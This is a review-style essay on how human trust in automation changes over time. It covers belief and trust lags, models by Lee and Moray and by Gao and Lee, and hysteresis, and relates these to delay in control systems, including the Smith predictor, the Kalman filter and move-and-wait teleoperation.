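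Individual estimates changed less evenly than this average suggests. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of estimates did not change after a result. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as the calculation. The 95% figure does not show that people reason almost perfectly, because selecting only the estimates that moved makes people look more responsive than they are. Still, the pattern looks more like dead time followed by a jump than like a smooth lag. Some of the dead time may come from how people report their estimates, as with Li's slider ratings.

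### Reputation, explanations and striking failures

People rarely wait for 19 results, let alone 680, before judging a system's reliability. They make up their minds, sometimes rightly, after hearing that the system is good, learning how it works, or seeing it fail badly once.

One failure can be enough to conclude that a controller is faulty if a working one would almost never fail that way. With 5% error rates, Wald's test stops after a single result that is at least 19 times as likely with a faulty controller as with a working one. Suppose a faulty controller shuts off the steam for no reason in one task out of 10, and a working one does so in one out of 1,000. Such a shutdown is 100 times as likely with the faulty controller, so an operator needs to see only one. If the alternatives are 99% and 50% reliability, any failure is 50 times as likely at 50%, so one is also enough.

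People seem to treat some failures as more revealing than others. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* cites research in which operators judged automation more harshly for failing on easy tasks than on difficult ones. The harsher judgment makes sense if a reliable system would rarely fail on an easy task, but it can mislead people when the task is easy for a person and hard for the machine.

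A failure can also shock an operator without being informative about the system's reliability. A 95% reliable system should be expected to make one mistake in its first 20 tasks, but an operator who expected perfection may still conclude from that mistake that it is unreliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that this is one reason people often underestimate imperfect automation, although the participants in the aerial search task overestimated it.

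Explanations also save time, because an operator who knows when a system fails doesn't need to estimate how often it fails. In the search task, the automated assistant gave a bad hint whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor. Someone who knew this rule and could see the data's age and the number of sensors could predict every failure without having seen any. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* similarly argues that people who can see the reasons for advice can judge it on its merits as well as on the system's track record.

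Such knowledge seems to matter a good deal outside the laboratory. *Understanding Is Key*, which studied a real automation system, found that operators' understanding of the automation was the strongest factor in their trust. However, an explanation that does not match the system can make an operator confident about the cases in which the system fails.

People may also need practice before they can use what a system reports about itself. *Learning to Trust* (2026) modeled people's answers and estimated that they initially assumed an AI was about 65% accurate when it reported 50% confidence. Over 50 trials, they largely learned what its confidence figures meant, even when the AI was systematically overconfident or underconfident, though some people did not.

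Reputation lets an operator use other people's results. A log of 1,000 tasks takes a minute to read and might have taken months to collect. In Guo and Yang's model, such a log would correspond to high starting values of α and β. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes earlier research in which people who knew an automated system's reliability developed more appropriate trust than people who had to guess it, who tended to expect too much. Reputation is accurate if the record is truthful and the system still does the same kind of work under the same conditions.

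People also carry beliefs about reliability from one task to a different one. In the experiment with the AI assistant, the assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on images, so its accuracy on one task was a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. Yet people whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

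A belief that forms quickly can be hard to change. High starting counts make a good reputation slow to wear off, just as a long run of successes does. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, found that even a first impression can last. They gave 80 people an automated assistant for judging whether images were mostly orange or mostly blue, and showed them the correct answer after each of 300 trials. For one group, the assistant's reliability fell in steps from 100% to 50%. For the other, it rose from 50% to 100%. The group that began with perfect advice reported higher trust throughout. The first 50 results had given each group a fair idea of how good the assistant was at that point, and the next 250 did not measurably shift either group's trust, even though the assistant's reliability changed.

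## Why trust follows belief with a further lag

In the sequence that Lee and See describe, trust comes after belief. Trust can therefore lag behind the evidence twice, first while the operator works out how reliable the automation is, and again while their attitude adjusts to that conclusion. Researchers have measured the total delay in several ways, but it is much less clear how much of it comes from each stage. This matters to anyone who wants to shorten the delay, because a better display can help people form a belief sooner but may do little for an attitude that is slow to change.

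### Trust rated after every trial

John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known early measurements of trust in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated juice plant, similar to the one Gao and Lee later modelled, for 60 trials over three days, the first ten of which were training. After each trial, they rated their trust in the plant from 1 to 10. According to Yang and colleagues, a pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust dropped sharply after those trials and rose only mildly while the pump worked.

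Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, describe the faults differently, with a pump failing for one trial on one day and for every trial on another. This description fits better with Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which reports both transient and continuous faults. The effects of both kinds on trust were "spread over several trials".

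Lee and Moray described this spread with an equation, which *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* gives as

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t).

T(t) is trust after trial t, and φ₁, the trust inertia, is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. P is the plant's performance, measured as total output divided by total input, and F is the fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and A₂ is negative because faults lower trust. The terms with φ₂ and φ₃ allow the previous trial's performance and fault to affect current trust beyond their effect on trust at the time. The last term, a(t), is random variation.

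Suppose φ₁ is 0.5, a fault takes 2 points off trust, and nothing else changes. A fault that lasts one trial leaves trust 2 points below normal on that trial, 1 point below on the next, then 0.5 and 0.25. If the fault continues, trust is 2 points below normal, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. The time constant is about 1.4 trials in both cases.

This equation relates events directly to trust, with no term for belief, so its inertia could come from belief or from trust. The instructions may also have encouraged participants to tie trust closely to performance, as Dekarske and colleagues point out. Lee and Moray told them to assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it.

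Dekarske and colleagues looked for inertia in a different task. Eighty people did 63 short searches alongside automated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the objects they found. When this capability varied from trial to trial, adding the history of trust ratings to the model cut its typical error from 0.097 to 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same model did slightly worse than one without history on a second group, for whom capability stayed constant for 21 trials at a time. Everyone in a group saw the trials in the same order, so some of the apparent effect of past trust may be due to that order.

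### Belief and trust as two lags

Gao and Lee gave belief its own equation. At each step, belief B moves part of the way toward the automation's true capability C, and trust T moves part of the way toward belief:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + noise

The value of b₁ depends on how clearly the display conveys capability. When b₁ is 1, belief catches up in one step, and when b₁ is 10, belief closes only a tenth of the gap in one step. The fraction s similarly sets how quickly trust adjusts, so a small s means strong inertia. Engineers call this two lags in series because the output of the first is the input of the second.

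Suppose capability drops from 1 to 0 at step 0, when belief and trust are both still 1, and ignore the noise. If b₁ is 2 and s is 0.5, belief falls to 0.5 at step 1. Trust moves halfway toward belief, from 1 to 0.75. At step 2, belief is 0.25 and trust is 0.5. The table continues the calculation and repeats it with b₁ at 10.

| Step | Belief, b₁ = 2 | Trust, b₁ = 2 | Belief, b₁ = 10 | Trust, b₁ = 10 |
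|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With the clearer display, trust halves by step 2 and is below 0.1 by step 6. With the poorer display, trust takes 8 steps to halve and 23 to drop just below 0.1. Almost all of the difference comes from belief, which takes 7 steps to halve when b₁ is 10, one step fewer than trust.

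Gao and Lee used these two values of b₁ to represent two versions of the juice plant experiment. One group of operators heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and another heard unrelated noise. The first group's trust was better calibrated and had less inertia. Gao and Lee chose the values partly by searching for a good fit, so the fivefold difference in b₁ was not measured. In one of the sound conditions, a b₁ of 1 fitted slightly better than the 2 they used (80% of the variance against 79%), but they had ruled out 1 because the plant's display was not perfectly transparent.

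The equations also don't specify how long a step lasts. Twenty-three steps take just under two minutes if a step is five seconds, and about an hour and a half if it is a four-minute trial. Gao and Lee took s = 0.5 from Lee and Moray's experiment, where each step was a whole trial. But Gao and Lee's simulated operators can switch several times within a trial, so the steps must be shorter, and the same value of s then means that trust changes much faster.

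Nobody can tell from a record of trust alone whether trust has a separate lag. If b₁ is 2 and s is 0.1, belief changes quickly and trust changes slowly. Trust then follows exactly the same path as it does when b₁ is 10 and s is 0.5. In both cases it goes to 0.95, then 0.88, and drops just below 0.1 at step 23. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter would have to ask people how often they expect the automation to be right and, separately, how much they trust it.

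Gao and Lee's results provide a rough test of whether trust lags behind belief. Their model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people relied on automatic control across the four conditions. For one condition, they also tried extreme values of s. The fit fell from 79% to 38% when s was 0, which means trust does not depend on belief, but only to 77% when s was 1, which means trust has no lag of its own. These data support the idea that reliance responds to capability, but they give very little reason to add a lag between belief and trust. A short lag could still exist, because Gao and Lee compared the share of each four-minute trial that people spent in automatic control, and a delay of a few seconds would hardly change that share.

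A newer experiment, reported in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, gives a similar answer. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise simulated robots searching for survivors, and modelled each person's trust in one-second steps, first with one lag and then with two. The second lag made little difference to the predictions for any participant, because it was at least 90% complete within a second. However, people reported their trust only occasionally, in steps of 5%, so the data could not reveal a second lag of a few seconds. The further lag is a reasonable assumption, but there is little evidence that it is separate from slow changes in belief.

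### From trust to a change of control

Reliance adds its own delay. In Gao and Lee's model, the operator switches to manual control when trust falls below confidence in their own skill by more than a threshold. They return to automatic control only when trust exceeds that confidence by the same amount. In between, they keep using the current mode. A threshold of 0.27 fitted well. With no threshold, the simulated operators kept switching back and forth within a trial, unlike the participants. With a threshold of 0.7, the simulated operators never changed their first decision.

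Suppose, in the same example, that the operator's confidence in their own skill stays at 0.7. They take over when trust falls below 0.43, at step 3 with the clearer display and step 10 with the poorer one. Suppose someone then repairs the controller after belief and trust have reached 0, and the operator can see that it works. Trust has to rise above 0.97 before they switch back to automation, which takes 8 steps with the clearer display. In this example, trust rises exactly as fast as it fell. The operator takes longer to switch back than to take over because trust has to change more, but someone who saw only when the operator switched might conclude that trust recovers slowly.

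Recovery takes much longer if the operator can see the controller's performance only while using it. An operator who has stopped using it learns nothing new about it, so in the model their belief drifts back toward their initial opinion, closing a fraction 1/b₀ of the gap at each step. If b₀ is 50, the value Gao and Lee settled on, and the initial belief was 1, the operator takes 175 steps to return to the controller instead of 8. Because they return by gradually forgetting the fault, they would do so just as soon if nobody had repaired it.

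Some automation avoids this problem because people can see how well it works without relying on it. An air traffic controller, for example, can watch how a radar system performs without accepting its information, but people can judge a photocopier's sorting function only by using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why people in some experiments returned promptly to automation that had recovered, while trust in Lee and Moray's pump did not recover fully. They showed the effect only in simulation. The juice plant data they used could not test it, because every trial began under automatic control, which let operators see how the controller performed.

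### Quick falls and slow recoveries

Many researchers describe trust as quick to fall and slow to return. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) timed both the fall and the return in a driving simulator. Forty drivers could watch videos on a tablet while the car drove itself on a motorway. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. Drivers were asked to rate their trust aloud from 1 to 7 at 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve.

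Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. The difference was not significant, but with 20 drivers in each group and a lot of variation between them, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers examined the recovery only in the early group. Trust was rising significantly 10 seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising over the next two ratings until it fully recovered.

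A single lag can produce nearly this pattern after a brief failure, although the pattern looks like a fast lag for losing trust and a slow one for regaining it. Suppose trust moves toward zero during a 20-second failure and then back toward its old level, with a time constant of 39 seconds in both directions. It is 40% down when the failure ends, 31% down 10 seconds after that, and 4% down 90 seconds after the failure ends. Trust falls only while the failure lasts, but the recovery has no such time limit. Lee and Moray's equation behaves the same way after a fault that lasts one trial.

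Trust was still rising more than 90 seconds after the second failure, which is evidence against a single time constant. This is not decisive, because Ebinger and colleagues also found that trust tends to build up during a drive, so part of the late rise may have been unrelated to recovery. A better test would be a failure that lasted long enough for trust to settle at a low level. Experimenters could then compare how long trust took to fall with how long it took to recover.

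The drivers' attention to the road did not follow the same pattern as their trust. They watched the road more after the failure began and less once it was over, and the researchers found no sign that the decrease was slower than the increase. By the end of the drive, monitoring did not differ significantly from its level at the start. If reliance simply followed trust, drivers should have gone back to their videos only as their trust returned. But the researchers averaged monitoring over one-minute periods, so they could have missed a difference of 20 or 30 seconds.

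In two experiments on a simulated process plant, published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation more when they trusted it less. Any sign that the automation was incompetent reduced their trust, even if it did not affect the plant's performance. Lee also found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it.

Operators who check more often see new evidence sooner. If a failure prompts an operator to check a display every minute instead of every five, the average wait before the operator sees a change drops from 2.5 minutes to 30 seconds. The wait is longest when trust is high, before the first failure, and shortest just after it. The shorter wait should help trust recover quickly, unless the operator has turned the automation off and has nothing to watch.

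Failures also tend to change trust more than successes do. In the picture recognition task that Yang and colleagues ran, people rated their trust in an automated aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, depending on whether the person's own answers were right, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. When the person's own answers were the same in both cases, a failure changed trust about three times as much as a success. Each trial took about 13 seconds, so roughly 40 seconds of correct recommendations could restore the trust lost after one failure.

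Some of this imbalance would appear even if people treated failures and successes alike. Trust averaged about 71 across the three groups at the end of the experiment. If someone at 71 moves a fixed fraction of the way toward 0 after a failure, and the same fraction of the way toward 100 after a success, they lose 2.4 times as much trust from a failure as they gain from a success. The observed ratios were 2.6 and 3.1. But this explanation implies that people who trust the aid more should also lose more trust when it fails. Yang and colleagues found that trust was higher with more reliable aids, but they found no significant difference in the size of the changes between aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. Guo and Yang's counting model instead gives failures and successes separate weights.

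People may also differ in whether they lose trust faster than they gain it. Williams and colleagues fitted a model in which trust could persist to a different degree when the robots were doing well than when they were doing badly, and grouped participants by the results. They classed 59.2% as ambivalent, meaning that these participants' trust changed about equally slowly in both directions. Another 32.6% were pessimistic, quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8.2% were optimistic, with the reverse pattern. For a typical pessimist, the fitted time constant was about 80 seconds when the robots performed poorly and more than five minutes when they performed well.

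The experiment is better evidence that people differ than that a third of them are pessimists. The percentages for the three groups correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, or 49 in total, although 51 took part. The sorting method divides people into as many groups as the researchers ask for, so the three groups may be parts of a continuous range. In the pessimistic group's model, the coefficient for performance is negative both when the robots do well and when they do badly, which, taken literally, means that better performance lowers these people's trust.

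### More than one speed

A model with one time constant is therefore too simple, although some of the usual evidence against it is weaker than it looks. Trust might change on several timescales. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* recommends that models include more than one, and describes three sources of trust that change at different speeds. Situational trust depends on present conditions, such as the weather or the operator's workload, and can change from moment to moment. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. Dispositional trust is a person's general attitude toward automation, which exists before they use the system.

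Ebinger and colleagues recorded changes over seconds and minutes, and Lee and Moray over trials and days, but much less evidence exists on months or years. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee note that studies that assume team members' trust converges typically last only hours or days. They suggest that on a long mission, such as deep space exploration, small early differences could instead lead members to different final levels of trust. A time constant from a half-hour experiment can't show whether trust will converge over such a mission, and it would be a risky basis for a display that adapts to an operator's estimated trust over a whole career.

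Hysteresis is another possible explanation. A system has hysteresis if its state depends on the path it took as well as on present conditions. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, then at 20 °C the heating is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling. A lag also makes the present state depend on the past, but that dependence fades if conditions stay constant for long enough, whereas with hysteresis it remains.

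Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues, in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose that trust works in this way. In their model, trust changes when the automation behaves differently from what the person expected, and inertia builds up the longer a person has held a stable level of trust or distrust. The same failure should then reduce trust less after a month of good service than on the first day. In the driving experiment, trust fell about equally after early and late failures, but the late failures came only about eight minutes further into the drive, which may be far too short for such inertia to build up.

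Experiments with rising and falling reliability give mixed support. The lasting first impression in Holland and Neyedli's 2025 experiment could be hysteresis or a lag too slow for trust to catch up within 300 trials. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports a similar experiment that found no difference in trust between people whose aid improved and people whose aid got worse. The experimenters did not tell participants whether their answers were right, so participants had little basis for updating their trust. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust fell in both groups, even though the automation was improving for one. Experimenters could distinguish hysteresis from a slow lag by raising the aid's reliability to a set level for one group, lowering it to the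 same level for another, holding it there and checking whether the two groups' trust ever meets.

Gao and Lee's switching threshold is also a form of hysteresis, and it is supported by more data. It keeps operators in automatic or manual control until the balance has clearly changed, which is consistent with how rarely the juice plant's operators switched. However, the threshold applies to reliance, so it doesn't show whether trust itself has hysteresis.

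### Slow trust and infrequent ratings

Some of the lag in these studies may come from how researchers measure trust. If trust changes suddenly at a random moment and people rate it every 40 seconds, the first rating to show the change will come 20 seconds later on average. When Williams and colleagues' participants had not reported their trust for 45 seconds, the simulation paused until they did. If the researchers carried each report forward until the next one, recorded trust will nearly always be the same from one second to the next. A model fitted to such a record will show strong inertia even for a person whose trust changes abruptly. Li's slider record, with its 30-second limit, has the same problem.

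Infrequent ratings can also make trust seem to change faster than it does. Ebinger and colleagues say that trust fell immediately, but they took the first rating 10 seconds after the end of a 20-second failure. Trust could have fallen in the first second or declined gradually over the full 30 seconds. Ratings taken after every trial, as in Lee and Moray's experiment, can't show how trust changes within a trial.

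Asking more often would help, but each question interrupts the task and reminds people to think about trust. Researchers could instead ask different people at different times, some 5 seconds after a failure starts and others after 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Each person would answer only once or twice, and their combined answers would show how trust changes over that minute.

Behaviour provides a more continuous record, but it can change when trust does not. In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, average trust stayed flat while the aid's reliability moved between 50% and 100%. But people tended to become more willing to change their answers to match the aid as it improved, and less willing as it got worse. The upward and downward trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant alone. The researchers conclude that people can depend on a system more without trusting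 it more.

Another explanation is that the disagreements changed. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are probably often unsure of those answers, whereas an aid that is right half the time also contradicts many answers they are sure of. People could therefore defer to the more accurate aid more often without changing their opinion of it.

### When slow trust makes sense

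A lag can be useful because individual results are noisy, and someone who reacts strongly to each one will often misjudge automation that hasn't changed. Suppose a controller is 90% reliable, and an operator moves their estimate of its reliability a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result, counting a success as 100% and a failure as 0%. The estimate's typical random error and how quickly it adjusts both depend on that fraction.

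| Fraction of the gap closed per result | Typical random error | Results needed to cover half of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 percentage points | 1 |
| 10% | 7 percentage points | 7 |
| 2% | 3 percentage points | 35 |

The best fraction depends on how fast the automation's reliability changes. If reliability drifts by about one percentage point per task, a fraction of about 3% gives the smallest error. That would be far too slow for a controller that can break down completely between one task and the next. No single speed is right for an operator who doesn't know which kind of change to expect, which may be why the people in Strickland and colleagues' experiments seemed to keep both a slow estimate and a fast one.

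This argument justifies slow belief better than a further lag in trust. If the operator's belief has already averaged out the noise, smoothing again delays their trust without making it much more accurate. A second round of smoothing would help more if belief fluctuated a lot. The switching threshold already keeps the operator from changing control too often.

The consequences of a mistake can justify a quick fall and a slow recovery in trust. In the earlier example of Wald's test, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, three failures in ten tasks were enough to reject the controller and 18 successes in a row were enough to accept it. If relying on a bad controller is much worse than rejecting a good one, the operator might accept only a 1% risk of relying on a bad one but a 20% risk of rejecting a good one. Two failures in a row would then be enough to reject the controller, while accepting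 it would take 26 successes in a row. The operator would be weighing the evidence correctly for what is at stake, even if an observer might call them a pessimist.

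## Why delay pushes decisions from feedback toward anticipation

A person who sees results late can still control a process by feedback, but only if they correct it gently. Suppose the juice plant operator has taken manual control, and the juice is 3 °C too cool. Once a minute, the operator checks the temperature display and changes the heat by just enough to close the gap shown. Each change takes three minutes to appear on the display.

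The first correction, at minute 0, is enough to bring the juice to the right temperature. But the display still reads 3 °C too cool at minutes 1 and 2, so the operator adds the same amount of heat twice more, and the juice ends up 6 °C too hot. If the operator keeps correcting this way, the juice becomes 12 °C too cool and then 21 °C too hot.

### How much correction a delay allows

For a controller that corrects continuously, the limit is easy to state. Let x be the error, τ (tau) the delay in seconds, and K the rate of correction:

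dx/dt = −K × x(t − τ)

At every moment, the controller reduces the error at a speed proportional to the error it sees, which is τ seconds old. If K is 0.1 per second and the display shows an error of 3 °C, the controller changes the temperature by 0.3 °C per second. The error dies away only if

Kτ < π/2, or about 1.57.

Kτ is the amount the controller corrects during one delay, before the first result comes back, as a share of the error on the display. Swings in the error grow once this share exceeds 157%. If it is 37% (1/e) or less, the error dies away without overshoot.

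The limit is π/2 because of the timing of the swings. At the limit, one full swing takes four delays, so the controller responds to the temperature from a quarter of a swing earlier. When the juice passes through the right temperature while warming, the display shows the coldest point of the swing, and the controller is heating the most. The same happens in reverse while the juice cools, so the swing never dies out.

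| Delay | Highest stable rate | Highest rate without overshoot | Length of one swing at the stable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 7.9 per second | 1.8 per second | 0.8 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0.16 per second | 0.037 per second | 40 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 0.026 per second | 0.0061 per second | 4 minutes |

The first row is about the delay of a simple reaction, and the second is the delay that Li fitted to people's trust ratings.

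A controller can handle a long delay by correcting more gently or by predicting. Without prediction, a controller with a 60-second delay and the highest correction rate that avoids overshoot needs about 4.6 minutes to remove 90% of a sudden error, including the first minute, when it has no information about the error. That is quick enough for a filter that clogs over a month, but a fault that lasts two minutes will be over before the correction has had much effect. Predicting means acting on where the process will be once the corrections already made have taken effect. This allows much faster correction but requires an internal model of the process. Prediction becomes necessary only when the delay is long and the process changes too fast for gentle correction.

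### Prediction in manual tracking

The best-studied case of people working against a delay is manual tracking, in which a person moves a joystick to keep a wandering dot at the centre of a screen. In the 1960s the American control engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that the person and the machine together behave much like the controller in the equation above, at least over the range of speeds that matters for stability. Their crossover model replaces K with the crossover frequency, which separates the slow dot movements that people can largely cancel from the fast ones they can't. It replaces τ with an effective time delay, which combines the time to see the error, the nerve delay and the muscle lag.

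The effective delay is usually between about 0.2 and 0.5 seconds. At 0.3 seconds, the limit on the rate is 5.2 per second, and people generally stay some way below it.

The same model fits many machines because people change their behaviour to suit the machine. If the joystick sets the dot's speed, they push the joystick roughly in proportion to the error. If it sets the dot's acceleration, as a thruster does on a spacecraft, reacting to the error alone would make the dot swing back and forth even without a delay. People then also respond to how fast the error is changing, so they act on where the dot is heading. This short-range prediction makes their effective delay longer. When the dot moves in a regular pattern, practised people can follow it with almost no lag, which nobody could do by reacting to an error that is already 0.2 seconds old.

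So even fast manual control involves some anticipation. But the crossover model describes a person who continuously watches a single error, so its numbers don't apply to a supervisor who checks a display every five minutes.

### Controllers with an internal model

Engineers have built prediction into automatic controllers since the 1950s. The Smith predictor, which Otto Smith published in 1957, runs a model of the process alongside the real one. The model produces two outputs, one without the delay and one with it, and the controller acts on

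reading + (model output without delay − model output with delay).

An operator of the juice plant who worked like this would turn up the heat once, at minute 0. At minute 1 the display still reads 3 °C too cool. The model without delay predicts an error of 0 °C, because the heat setting is now right. The model with delay predicts an error of −3 °C, because the change can't have reached the display yet. The formula gives −3 + (0 − (−3)) = 0, so the operator leaves the heat alone.

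The controller still uses feedback. If a cold batch of juice comes through, the reading at minute 3 might be 2 °C too cool when both models give zero. The formula then gives −2, and the operator adds 2 °C of heat. The controller predicts the effects of its own actions and uses the delayed reading only to correct for the model's errors. It can't detect the cold batch any sooner than an ordinary controller could.

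A wrong model of the delay also causes errors. Suppose the operator thinks the delay is three minutes, but it is really four. At minute 3 they expect the juice to be at the right temperature, see that it is still 3 °C too cool, and conclude that something else has cooled it. They add enough heat to warm it by another 3 °C, and the juice ends up 3 °C too hot once both corrections take effect.

The Kalman filter, published by Rudolf Kalman in 1960, deals with a different difficulty, which is that readings are noisy. It makes a prediction, compares it with the reading, and moves part of the way toward the reading:

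new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

The gain depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the reading. In the simplest case it is P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the sensor's error. Suppose the model predicts 72 °C with a variance of 1, and the sensor reads 67 °C with a variance of 4. The gain is 1/5, or 0.2, and the new estimate is 71 °C. With a better sensor that has a variance of 0.25, the gain would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 68 °C.

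If the reading is old, the filter can correct its estimate for when the sensor took the reading, then use the model to project that estimate to the present. The estimate becomes less certain as it is projected further. In the first example, the variance after the correction is 0.8. If unpredictable changes in the plant add 0.2 every minute, the typical error grows from 0.9 °C to 1.2 °C after three minutes and to 3.6 °C after an hour. A long delay therefore makes prediction more necessary but less accurate.

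Some learning rules for belief and trust have the form of a Kalman filter. In Gao and Lee's equation for belief, 1/b₁ acts as the gain, although a Kalman filter would calculate the best gain from the noise and the rate of change.

### Sheridan's model of trust

In 2019 Sheridan proposed reinterpreting three existing models to describe trust in automation. The first is signal detection, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. The second describes how well calibrated people's estimates of statistical quantities are, and the third is control based on an internal model. In the paper's abstract, Sheridan calls the trust version of the third "model-based open-loop control".

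In the juice plant, the hidden state in such a model might be how capable the automatic controller is. The prediction would be what the operator expects the controller to do next, such as hold the juice at 72 °C through the coming batch. The measurement would be the temperature on the display, and the correction would be the change in the operator's belief, and then in trust, when the measurement differs from the prediction. An operator who leaves the controller on for the whole batch acts on the prediction before any of the batch's results are available, so the decision is open-loop in that respect.

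Sheridan offered the three models as a source of trust measures for future experiments and designs, and makes no claim about delay or verification in the abstract. The proposal provides terms for describing Li's argument, but it is not evidence that longer delays change how people decide.

In a second paper from the same year, on individual differences, Sheridan reversed the idea so that the automation would keep an internal model of its user. It would estimate what the user is likely to do in given circumstances and adapt its behaviour accordingly. Sheridan mentioned the Kalman filter as a hint of how to build such a model, and described the paper as a concept paper without data.

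The stability limit does not apply easily to trust. The juice swung from hot to cold because each reading reflected the operator's own earlier corrections, but a controller's capability usually doesn't depend on what the operator thinks of it. An operator whose belief lags behind that capability will be wrong for a while, and may take over at the wrong moment, but the lag won't produce growing swings. This is a reason to doubt that slow trust literally makes reliance unstable, as Lee and See predict; badly timed reliance seems more likely.

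There are at least two exceptions. The first is that reliance affects what the operator can see, which is one reason Gao and Lee modelled trust and reliance as a closed loop. If an operator turns off a broken controller, gradually forgets the fault, turns it on again and finds it still broken, they will alternate between using it and not using it. But the cause is missing information, so faster perception would not help much. The second exception is automation that adapts to its user, as in Sheridan's second paper. The user and the automation would then each react to the other's delayed reactions, and the stability limit could matter a good deal.

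### Moving and waiting

The clearest evidence that delay changes how people act comes from remote manipulators, mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began studying them in the early 1960s for use in space. A signal sent to the Moon and back through a relay satellite takes five to six seconds.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple task took with a delay and concluded that, at least in some circumstances, they could predict this time from measurements that did not depend on the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, explained why. Without being told to, most operators made a movement, stopped, and waited to see the result before making the next, so the time a task took depended mainly on how many separate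 movements it needed.

Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970) tested a full mechanical arm with six directions of movement in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a thesis that Sheridan supervised. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole onto a peg. They saw the arm only on a television screen. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running a single video tape through two recorders, the first recording and the second playing back. After practising for four and a half hours each, the students did 360 trials in total, half of them with the delay.

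With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long. Everyone moved, then waited, including the people in the preliminary tests, though nobody had suggested it and none of them knew of the earlier studies. At first they moved too far in every direction, but they overshot less with practice. They made large movements to carry an object across the table and many small ones to line it up, waiting after each.

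Without the delay, the same students had worked differently. Television gave them a poor sense of depth, so they moved the object quickly back and forth around the right position until it looked right. This method relied on continuous feedback, which became impossible when the picture was 3.5 seconds old.

Average task time rose linearly with the average number of waits, which confirmed Ferrell's finding. The time with a delay is roughly the time without it plus one delay for each wait. With a 3.5-second delay, a task that normally takes 5 seconds and needs 12 waits should take about 5 + 12 × 3.5 = 47 seconds. The real figure is a little higher because each wait lasted slightly longer than the delay. The tenfold increase in task time depends on the length of the delay.

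All of this is better described as intermittent feedback than as open-loop control. A person acts on a prediction for a stretch of time and then checks the result. Each movement is open-loop while it lasts, but the operator corrects it with the next one. The same description fits the Smith predictor, which keeps comparing its model with the delayed reading.

Ferrell's results support the objection. The number of waits rose with the logarithm of the ratio between the distance to be covered and the error the task allowed. This would be expected if each movement misses by a roughly fixed share of the distance it covers. If the share is a tenth, a movement of 100 mm misses by 10 mm, the next by 1 mm and the one after that by 0.1 mm. A task that allows an error of 1 mm then takes two movements, and one that allows 0.1 mm takes three. People got their precision from repeated checks, so their predictions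 only had to bring them closer each time.

Li's third premise holds up better as a claim about how long a person acts on a prediction. That time grows with the delay, from a fraction of a second in ordinary tracking to 3.5 seconds in Black's experiment and minutes or hours in a slow plant. The person still receives feedback, but gets fewer corrections in the same amount of time.

The move-and-wait strategy also depends on having time to wait. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study with remote surgery in mind, had people follow a path with a remote instrument. At delays above 1.5 seconds, they moved and paused, which kept them accurate but slowed them down. When the researchers set a pace and a 90-second time limit to prevent pausing, accuracy at those delays got much worse, and some people couldn't finish. They still had good reason to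 anticipate, but they couldn't do it well enough without the pauses.

In Black's tasks, waiting only took time, because a wooden block stays where it is. But many things that people supervise keep changing during the wait. A car keeps moving, and a faulty controller keeps spoiling juice. When waiting does harm, people need better predictions or a shorter feedback loop.

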